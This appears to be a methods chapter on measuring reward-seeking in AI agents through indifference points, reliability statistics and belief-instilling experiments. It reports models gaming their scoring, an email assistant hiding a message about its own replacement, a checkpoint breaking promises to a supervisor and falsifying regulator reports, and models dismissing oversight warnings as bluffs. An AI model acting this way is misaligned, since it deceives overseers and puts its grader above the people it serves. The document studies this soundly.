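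Human answers to similar questions are only moderately repeatable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey that asked 3,712 Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The correlation between the two years' answers was 0.47, and 41% of respondents switched to another of the four answers. In a Berlin study with a six-month gap, the correlation was 0.54.

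Researchers have retested human indifference points as well as ratings. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, offered 23 students a choice between a small hypothetical sum and a larger one that came with a delay, a risk of getting nothing or a long walk. Each student took the tests three times, two weeks apart. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* retested the sums at which people would switch between harder and easier memory tasks. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) pooled 30 publications on delay and risk.

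| What people traded or rated | Source | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take financial risk, after two years | Bakshi and colleagues | 0.47 |
| Willingness to take financial risk, after six months | Bakshi and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Money against risk | Escobar and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Money against delay | Escobar and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Money against walking | Escobar and colleagues | 0.62 |
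| Money against delay or risk, pooled | *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis* | 0.67 |
| Money against mental effort | *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* | 0.80 |

The effort figures are the closest human equivalent to the score-or-task offer, but both samples were small. The 95% interval for walking is 0.38 to 0.79.

People are sensitive to format too. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people traded money against delay in two ways, by selecting a time or a sum. The results from the two formats correlated at 0.66 in the first phase and 0.41 in the second.

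The human figures should not be used as a pass mark for models, because people change between tests. The 2007 and 2009 surveys also fell on either side of a financial crisis. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that 60% to 80% of the variance in the changed answers was noise and the rest was real change. A model with fixed weights does not change between tests, so its retest reliability on an identical prompt should be close to 1.

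An unreliable measure is also often good enough in human studies, because they compare the averages of large groups. A claim about one model's motivation is more like a diagnosis of one patient, so it requires a more precise measurement.

### Error in points

For a claim about one model, it helps to express error in the same units as the indifference point. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between one measured value and the average over all acceptable ways of measuring it:

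SEM = √σ²(error) = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of all the measured values. The smallest detectable change (SDC) is the smallest difference between two measurements that exceeds what error would usually produce:

SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The formula includes √2 because both measurements contain error. With the 1.96 multiplier, two measurements of an unchanged model will differ by more than the SDC only 5% of the time, if the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped.

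In an invented example, researchers make the score-or-task offer to many models, each trained with a different recipe. The task is still worth 100 points, and the indifference points vary for five reasons.

| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between models | 225 | 15 |
| Wording | 100 | 10 |
| System prompt | 36 | 6 |
| Training seed | 25 | 5 |
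| Sampling | 4 | 2 |

The sampling figure is close to the standard error of 1.8 points from 750 runs of one prompt. The seed figure is smaller than the one in the earlier retraining example, and its true value for any real model is unknown.

Suppose the researchers use one wording and one system prompt for each model and want to draw conclusions about training recipes. The last four sources are then all error, with a total variance of 165. Reliability is 225 / 390 = 0.58 and the SEM is √165 = 12.8 points. The SDC is 36 points, so even a 30-point drop, from 80 to 50, could easily be error.

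A better design crosses ten wordings with four system prompts, which gives 40 prompts. Averaging divides the wording variance by 10, the system-prompt variance by 4 and the sampling variance by 40. It doesn't reduce the seed variance, because every prompt goes to the same trained model:

σ²(error) = 100/10 + 36/4 + 25 + 4/40 = 44.1

Reliability rises to 0.84 and the SDC falls to 18 points. The Spearman–Brown formula with K = 40 would give 0.98, which is far too high. It assumes that every source of error varies independently across the 40 measurements, but the prompts contain only ten wordings and four system prompts, and the seed never varies.

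If the claim concerns only the checkpoints the researchers tested, differences due to the training seed are real differences between those checkpoints, so their variance of 25 moves from the error variance to the real variance. Reliability becomes 250 / 269.1 = 0.93, and the SDC falls to 12 points.

| Design | What the claim is about | Reliability | SEM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Training recipes | 0.58 | 12.8 | 36 |
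| 40 prompts | Training recipes | 0.84 | 6.6 | 18 |
| 40 prompts | These checkpoints | 0.93 | 4.4 | 12 |

A 15-point difference between two models is therefore enough to conclude that one checkpoint has a lower indifference point than the other, but not that its training recipe usually produces a lower one. More wordings would help only a little with the claim about recipes, because seed variance alone keeps the SDC at about 14 points. Training three models with each recipe would lower the SDC from 18 to 14.5 points.

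Using 40 prompts doesn't require 40 times as many runs. If the researchers spread the original 750 runs over all 40 prompts, the sampling variance of the average stays at about 4 instead of falling to 0.1, but the SDC for the two checkpoints rises only from 12 to about 13 points. One or two runs of each prompt at each offer are therefore much more useful than 50 runs of one prompt.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give a rule for deciding what to average. If the reported result names a condition, as "accuracy with two solved examples" does, that condition is part of the question and needs its own result. If the result doesn't name the condition and any version of it would have served equally well, the researcher should average over the versions. An indifference point "under the company's standard system prompt" therefore has no error from the choice of system prompt, while a point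 for "the model" does. Li and Ni want researchers to decide which result they are reporting before the analysis, so that they can't choose whichever definition gives the smaller error.

### Giving both checkpoints the same wordings

The figures of 12 and 18 points apply when each model gets its own random selection of prompts. If both get the same prompts, as in the earlier comparison of two versions under five wordings, any prompt effects they share cancel in the difference between the models.

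Suppose 70 of the 100 units of wording variance are shifts that affect every model equally, and so are 20 of the 36 units for system prompts. With the same 40 prompts for both checkpoints, the error variance that remains for each is

30/10 + 16/4 + 4/40 = 7.1

Using the same wordings lowers the SDC from 12 points to about 7 for the two checkpoints, but only from 18 to 16 for the training recipes, because it doesn't remove the variation between seeds. The 15-point difference is still slightly too small to support the broader claim about the recipes.

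How much of the wording error cancels when comparing models depends on how similar the models are. In the waiting study, putting the offer in the first person lowered the price for some models and raised it for others, so a comparison between those models would keep much of the error. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are probably more alike.

Li and Ni likewise score every model on one fixed set of prompts, and they note that their guarantee against false winners covers only that set. A researcher who wants to generalise to other prompts has to treat the wordings as a sample, as the calculation above does.

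### What each kind of claim requires

Ranking models requires their order to stay the same across acceptable prompts. A shift that moves all the models equally doesn't change their order, so the relevant ICC is the one for consistency. If errors are bell-shaped, a reliability of 0.58 means that a randomly chosen pair of models ends up in the right order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.84 the figure is 87%. A researcher can say that one particular model ranks above another only if the difference between them is larger than the SDC for that pair. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a 5% error rate for each pair would produce about two false differences even if all ten were identical. A full ranking therefore needs a stricter limit for each pair.

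Averages can also hide a reversal in ranking. Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B on a set of science questions by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 when it contained two. The average put Qwen ahead by 6.4. Li and Ni name a winner only when the models rank in the same order in every condition. Someone who ranks agents by their indifference points could apply the same rule to system prompts, and report no overall ranking if a "careful engineer" prompt reverses the order.

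Researchers may also use a ranking of models to claim that the indifference point predicts something else, such as how often models cheat on tests. Unreliable measurements weaken such correlations. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.70, the observed correlation will be about 0.38. The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but it can give impossible results when the reliability estimates are poor. Li and Ni found that the corrected correlation between two measures of difficulty was greater than 1 in absolute value in 70 of 100 groups of training images. With only a few models, it is safer to report the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities.

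To detect a change between two model versions, a researcher should give both the same prompts and find a difference larger than the SDC. The SDC limits only false alarms, so a real change can still be missed. If the SDC and the true drop are both 12 points, the measured drop will exceed the SDC only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true drop must be about 17 points, or the SEM must be smaller. A measured drop of less than 12 points is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

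To place one model above or below the score maximiser's prediction of 80, its point has to be more than 1.96 × SEM away from 80. The √2 drops out because only one value is measured. With the 40 prompts, the required distance is 8.6 points for a particular checkpoint and 13 for a training recipe. A wording that raises every model's point by 10 also raises this one by 10, and that shift doesn't cancel because the prediction of 80 is calculated, not measured. The reliability coefficient doesn't help here, since it describes differences between models.

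The prediction may have its own error. If the 80% success rate comes from 50 attempts at the task, its standard error is almost 6 percentage points. Combined with the SEM of 4.4, this means the checkpoint's indifference point must be about 14 points from 80, instead of 8.6, to differ reliably from the prediction. With a thousand attempts, the prediction's error would barely raise the 8.6-point threshold.

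Showing that a model's indifference point is 80 is harder than showing that it isn't. With one prompt and an SEM of 12.8, a measured point of exactly 80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 55 to 105. That range covers both an agent that dislikes effort and one that cares about the user's program. To establish that the true value is within 5 points of 80, the researcher would need an SEM of about 2.5, which takes about 16 wordings even for one checkpoint under one system prompt.

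### The missing threshold

No single threshold for an acceptable indifference point suits every claim, because the error must be small compared with the difference on which the claim depends. An SEM of 6 points is small enough to separate an agent that stops for 40 points from one that stops only for 110, but too large to tell 80 from 85. A researcher can meet this standard by stating the difference in points before the experiment and choosing enough wordings, system prompts and trained models to detect it.

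A fixed cut-off such as 0.80 has the advantage that researchers can't adjust it to fit their results. Stating the required difference in advance gives the same protection, and readers can judge whether that difference was reasonable. The coefficient is still worth reporting, along with the SEM and the list of what counted as error.

A more serious problem is that one SEM may not suit every model, since rewording moves the point further when the choice curve is shallow. If half the models have a wording standard deviation of 2 points and the other half 14, the average variance is the 100 in the example, but the corresponding standard deviation of 10 points is too high for the first half and too low for the second. The researcher should therefore calculate each model's error from its own results across wordings.

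These estimates are rough too. A standard deviation of 10 points calculated from ten wordings has a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points, and one of 6 points calculated from four system prompts has a 95% interval of about 3 to 22. A difference only slightly larger than the SDC is therefore weak evidence. If the claim has to hold across system prompts, testing more of them may be the most useful next step.

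## When a stable point is evidence of reward-seeking

Suppose the coding agent's indifference point stays within a few points of 80 across forty prompts, and repeat measurements agree. That is precise enough for a claim about this checkpoint's indifference point. A claim that the agent seeks reward needs a further argument with three premises:

1. The point stays the same when a change has no bearing on reward, such as a new order of the options.
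2. The point moves in the predicted direction when a change does bear on reward, such as news that nobody will record the score.
3. No other explanation fits both facts as well. The main rivals are arithmetic, obedience to a goal stated in the prompt, an exploit heuristic and recognition of the test.

If all three hold, the best explanation is that the agent's choices depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An explanation that nobody has thought of could still turn out to be better.

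Stability alone provides very little evidence of reward-seeking. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose a reward-seeker would show a stable point of 80 with a probability of 0.9, and an agent that only multiplies 0.8 by 100 would show one with a probability of 0.95. Finding a stable 80 would then leave the odds between them almost unchanged. A stronger test is whether the point moves off the ladder of offered amounts when the agent comes to believe that nobody records the score. If the probability of this were 0.7 for the reward-seeker and 0.05 for the agent that only multiplies, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of reward-seeking by 14.

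### Stability when a reward is at stake

Most tests of stability use gambles, money or waiting time, with no grader involved. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to testing reward-seeking. It describes a test of checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. A hint in the prompt marked an odd number as the rewarded answer, which conflicted with the direct instruction, and the researchers recorded how often each checkpoint followed the hint. They didn't vary the size of the reward, so the test has no indifference point.

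Paraphrasing the instructions had a large effect on how often the models followed the hint, but a late checkpoint always followed it more often than an early one or the released o3. That would support a comparison between checkpoints, but not a claim about how strongly any one of them pursues reward.

Even the order may hold only within one kind of test. Højmark and colleagues ran five other tests on an early and a late o3 checkpoint. Four put the grader's preference in the prompt or in a file the model could find, and one asked the model directly which party it tried to please. The early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking in two tests, the late one in two, and they tied in one. To claim that a point holds under irrelevant changes, an experimenter should therefore vary the test itself as well as its phrasing.

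### A threshold that should have moved

An indifference point that never moves might be a fixed response, unrelated to the rewards on offer. Bin Tareaf (August 2026) tested for this with a bargaining game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. In the usual version, refusing gives the second player nothing, so a player who wants points should accept any offer. In the altered version, refusing gives that player 40 points, so they should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. The player chooses only between two amounts of points, with no work to do and no grader.

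At first, each model responded to offers it had made itself. People tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. A model that had memorised this habit would act just like one that followed the payoffs, except at offers between 30 and 40 points. Seven of the nine models never faced such an offer, so their responses could not show which of the two they were doing. Bin Tareaf therefore gave twelve models the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. The table shows how each model's threshold, the highest offer it usually refused, changed when refusing began to earn 40 points.

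| Change in the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| Moved part of the way | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Moved the wrong way | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 |
| No threshold in the altered version | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

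R1-Distill, the only model with reasoning training, refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30 is close to the one people tend to use, but whenever the model accepted 33, it got 7 points fewer than it would have by refusing. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

The count of one in twelve may be slightly too low. Qwen2.5-7B's new threshold also fits the payoffs, because a model loses nothing by refusing an offer of 40 to receive 40. The models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning of the Qwen3 models. Frontier models that calculate expected values reliably would probably choose thresholds that fit the payoffs.

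Whichever model gets the score-or-task offer, an overall rate can hide the fact that it has no threshold. A model that refused everything in the altered game would still choose correctly at six of the eight offers where the choice matters. Similarly, an agent that never stops for points could look sensible on a ladder of mostly low offers.

Second, the indifference point has to move to the right place. In Bin Tareaf's other games, changes of form, such as putting a character description in a table, significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, such as a self-interested character. Responding more to content than to form is a good sign, but in the bargaining game, two models' indifference points moved the wrong way in response to the payoffs.

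R1-Distill's result could also come from arithmetic alone, since a program that compares 37 with 40 would do the same. Changing the odds in the score-or-task offer would not rule this out. A useful test keeps the numbers the same and changes what the score is or whether it counts.

The toy test included one such change. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint when the prompt called the rewarded quantity a "score" or a "grade", but not when the prompt called it a "cost" or a "loss". If the checkpoint had been copying any number the prompt marked, the label would have made no difference. The label might still have worked as an implied instruction, since a prompt that displays a score suggests that someone wants it to be high.

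### Obeying a goal the prompt doesn't state

A test for reward-seeking has to leave out instructions such as "maximise your score", and could also forbid the rewarded action. In the toy test, the researchers told the late checkpoint that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, with increasing emphasis, that they didn't want it to do so. It still followed the hint in some runs. It also followed the hint when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, sometimes after writing that the warning was a bluff.

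These results count against simple obedience, but they don't rule out a more convoluted kind, in which the model decides that the developers secretly want it to find the hint. The model often reasoned this way. An experimenter can't easily settle the matter by reading the reasoning, because it switched between so many guesses about the purpose of the test that it could support almost any explanation of the final choice.

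### Reasoning training and score-raising behaviour

An exploit heuristic is harder to rule out, because training that rewards high scores could produce either a habit of exploiting flaws in the scoring or a motive to seek reward. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model can log an invalid sale to meet a quota. In another, it is asked to summarise an article but the file is empty, and it can learn from the prompt that only the format of its answer will be checked.

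The study compared four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model exploited its scoring more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already been trained on written reasoning from other reasoning models. On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

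A habit of editing test files can't explain dishonest sales records, so the rise outside coding suggests that training had a broader effect, but not necessarily that it produced a motive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the behaviour carried over from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Some earlier models also struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all, so part of the rise reflects ability.

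The deeper problem is that most of the settings kept the scoring rule fixed, so a model that makes up a summary when a file is empty gets the same score whether it is seeking the score, has a habit of filling gaps, or treats an incomplete answer as worse for the user. When the researchers told models they could skip an impossible item, the rate of made-up summaries fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Many of the models may therefore have been trying to complete the assignment as they understood it.

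Two settings did compare conditions. In one, an email assistant reads a colleague's message suggesting that the user replace either the email assistant or a Slack assistant. The measure is how much more often the email assistant hides the message when it would be the one replaced. A model could hide the message to protect its rating, but also to avoid being replaced.

The effect of reasoning effort is ambiguous too. If models exploited their scoring deliberately, they should do it more when they reason more. All six models tested at different levels of effort exploited it more at high effort than at low, but the difference was often small. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off, which looks more like habit than intent.

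### Opposed beliefs about the grader

To separate motive from habit, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by training models on invented documents, written as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code written with list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python). They never show a model acting on this, so the models being trained can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

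An early version that described only one party's preference failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them. A model that cared only about users might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

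gap = R(grader prefers them, developer doesn't) − R(developer prefers them, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the style the grader rewards. Neither style makes the code better, so the model has little other reason to switch.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained each to please one of three targets: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with its own target. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 percentage points. The one failure was the version trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three other sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think the training was too weak to reverse it.

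A second check, which bears on the exploit heuristic, used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems until they learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, and a habit of editing test files gives a model no reason to change how it builds a list. Training that rewarded a specific exploit had apparently also made the models more responsive to what they believed the grader rewarded.

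### Early and late checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences influenced the model's choices more at the last checkpoint than at the first, whether they conflicted with the user, the developer or European law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

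The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
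| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. The opposite documents had a large effect and made it keep the promise. Its honesty depended on whether it expected honesty to score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

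These effects are large compared with the wording effects in earlier examples. The gap is about 0.75 logits for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. If effects of this size carried over to an agent whose choice curve has a slope of 0.06, the change of belief would move its indifference point by about 12 points and 70 points respectively, compared with 10 points for a rewording that has an effect of 0.6 logits. Nobody has tested whether these effects carry over.

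One alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint recalls the documents more often. It mentioned them more in its reasoning, and it mentioned almost nothing from them except the grader's preferences. A model that doesn't recall what the developer wants isn't choosing between the developer's preferences and the grader's. When the researchers kept only the runs in which the model recalled a preference correctly, the gap still grew, but this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of ten task sets. This explanation weakens the claim that the model knowingly defied its developers, though some transcripts show it doing so. It weakens the claim of reward-seeking less, because a model that thinks first of the grader and acts on that thought fits the definition.

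The trend comes from a single training run, and OpenAI never released these checkpoints. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that training on the documents had failed.

Even a clear gap doesn't show why the model cares about the grader. It might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek high scores to avoid being retrained. A commenter told one of the researchers behind the toy test that a model with long-term plans would probably not expose itself with such a crude trick. The researcher replied that nothing in the model's training so far had penalized exposure. The motive matters for Redwood's proposal to satisfy a reward-motivated AI with points that have no effect on training, because those points would be worthless to a model that wants only to avoid retraining.

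### Offers stated in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues could have saved a great deal of effort by stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They tried this too, and it worked when they told a model which party to please. It also showed that both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader. But it couldn't measure how strongly:

- When the system or developer message stated the conflict, the early checkpoint leaned towards the grader more than the late one, which is the reverse of the result from training on documents.
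- When the user's message stated it, the late checkpoint leaned further towards the grader against the user (69 points to 56), but the two were about equal against OpenAI's leadership.
- In GPT-5.5, the lean towards the grader was 19 points against the leadership and 40 against the user. It became −9 and −5 after the researchers added a one-line label suggesting that the task was about a subtle bug.

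The researchers blame the models' growing tendency to reason about the test. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the grader favored double quotation marks and that the test might be checking for loyalty to OpenAI, then used single ones. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call such experiments "bound to fail" as reliable measurements.

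That verdict rests partly on their expectation that reward-seeking grows during training, which is also what they wanted to test. Someone who doubted that expectation could trust the prompts instead. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to a stated preference whatever its motives. However, the reversal in GPT-5.5 is evidence that the measure doesn't capture a fixed tendency, regardless of what one expects from training, because the measure changed sign in response to one irrelevant line.

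An offer of points instead of a task has the same weakness, because the points exist only in the prompt. An agent that always recognises the offer as a test and does the task to look conscientious would turn down the points every time, and so would an agent devoted to its user. Testing more wordings would make the measurement more precise but would not distinguish between the two agents.

A better experiment would use training to instill different beliefs in two copies of a model, then test both on the same ladder with the same wordings. Copy A's training documents would say that the grader counts points taken for stopping, while the developers want every task finished. Copy B's would say that the grader ignores those points and counts only finished tasks, while the developers want agents to take the points and stop.

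| What drives the choice | Point for copy A | Point for copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | About 80 | Above the ladder |
| The developers' wishes | Above the ladder | Below the ladder |
| Arithmetic alone | 80 | 80 |

The difference between the two points would be evidence of reward-seeking only if it exceeded the smallest detectable change. A stable 80 in copy A would be uninformative alone, since two of the three agents show it. The researchers should also train each copy several times, because the additional training adds random variation. When Højmark and colleagues trained one such copy of a smaller model five times, the rate they measured ranged only from 82% to 86%, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their training documents.

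This experiment requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Outsiders testing a closed model may be able to change only the prompt. Their results can suggest reward-seeking but don't reliably measure its strength.

### From stated choices to work

All of this assumes that a choice between two options reveals something about how a model acts elsewhere. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested that assumption in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), using 72 possible recipients of donations. They asked five unnamed frontier models which recipient they preferred in every possible pair, and separately had them rank 36 of the recipients. The two orders correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model, so the preferences were very consistent across methods.

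The preferences then predicted some behaviour much better than others:

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which recipient to choose | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
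| Multi-step research and hacking tasks for a recipient's benefit | No detectable effect in any model |

The clearest effect on accuracy was tiny. One model answered 89.5% of questions correctly for its most preferred recipients and 88.9% for its least preferred. The multi-step task result is less informative because the researchers used only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

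The high correlation between measured preferences and donation advice isn't surprising, because the two questions are nearly the same. Slama and colleagues think the preferences probably reflect associations learned from training data, and that training for helpfulness may also keep models working equally hard for everyone. A stable indifference point could have a similar origin, and it might predict the agent's answers to other offers of points very well while barely predicting what the agent does during the task.

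The comparison has limits, since a donation to a stranger isn't a score for the model, and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. A model might ignore a charity's income and still work harder for its own reward. But a claim about reward-seeking should include some evidence from the agent's work, such as whether it actually abandons a half-finished program when the offer rises above its indifference point.

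### When the point is unstable

An unstable point also doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a model may seek reward only in some contexts. Suppose the agent's point is 79 and 81 in two coding tools that resemble its training, and 140 and 145 in two chat applications. The point is steady within each setting, and in the coding tools it is where a reward-seeker's would be. Pooling all four results gives an average of 111 with a standard deviation of 36, which looks like a failed measurement.

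Reward-seeking can also cause instability, because the agent may think a change affects its reward when the experimenter considers it irrelevant. If "finish now with 60 points" makes the agent suspect that the grader is checking for laziness, and "take 60 points and stop" doesn't, its indifference point will differ between the two wordings, even though they mean the same to a person. An agent that doesn't care about the grader would have no reason to respond to that cue.

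This reply can make the claim untestable, because a stable point would support reward-seeking and an unstable one would be compatible with it. Before measuring anything, the experimenter should therefore name the settings in which reward-seeking is likely, and then test the prediction with new wordings in those settings. Dividing the data afterwards into groups that happen to agree would not be evidence of reward-seeking.

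Even a stable average over runs can hide rare reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of a grader without saying so. Suppose the agent with a slope of 0.06 took the points in 5% of runs however few were offered, and otherwise behaved as usual. Its indifference point would fall only from 80 to about 78, a change too small for the measurement to detect. The lowest offers would reveal more. At an offer of 10 points, the share of runs in which it stopped would rise from about 1.5% to 6.4%, and the experimenter could read the reasoning in those runs.
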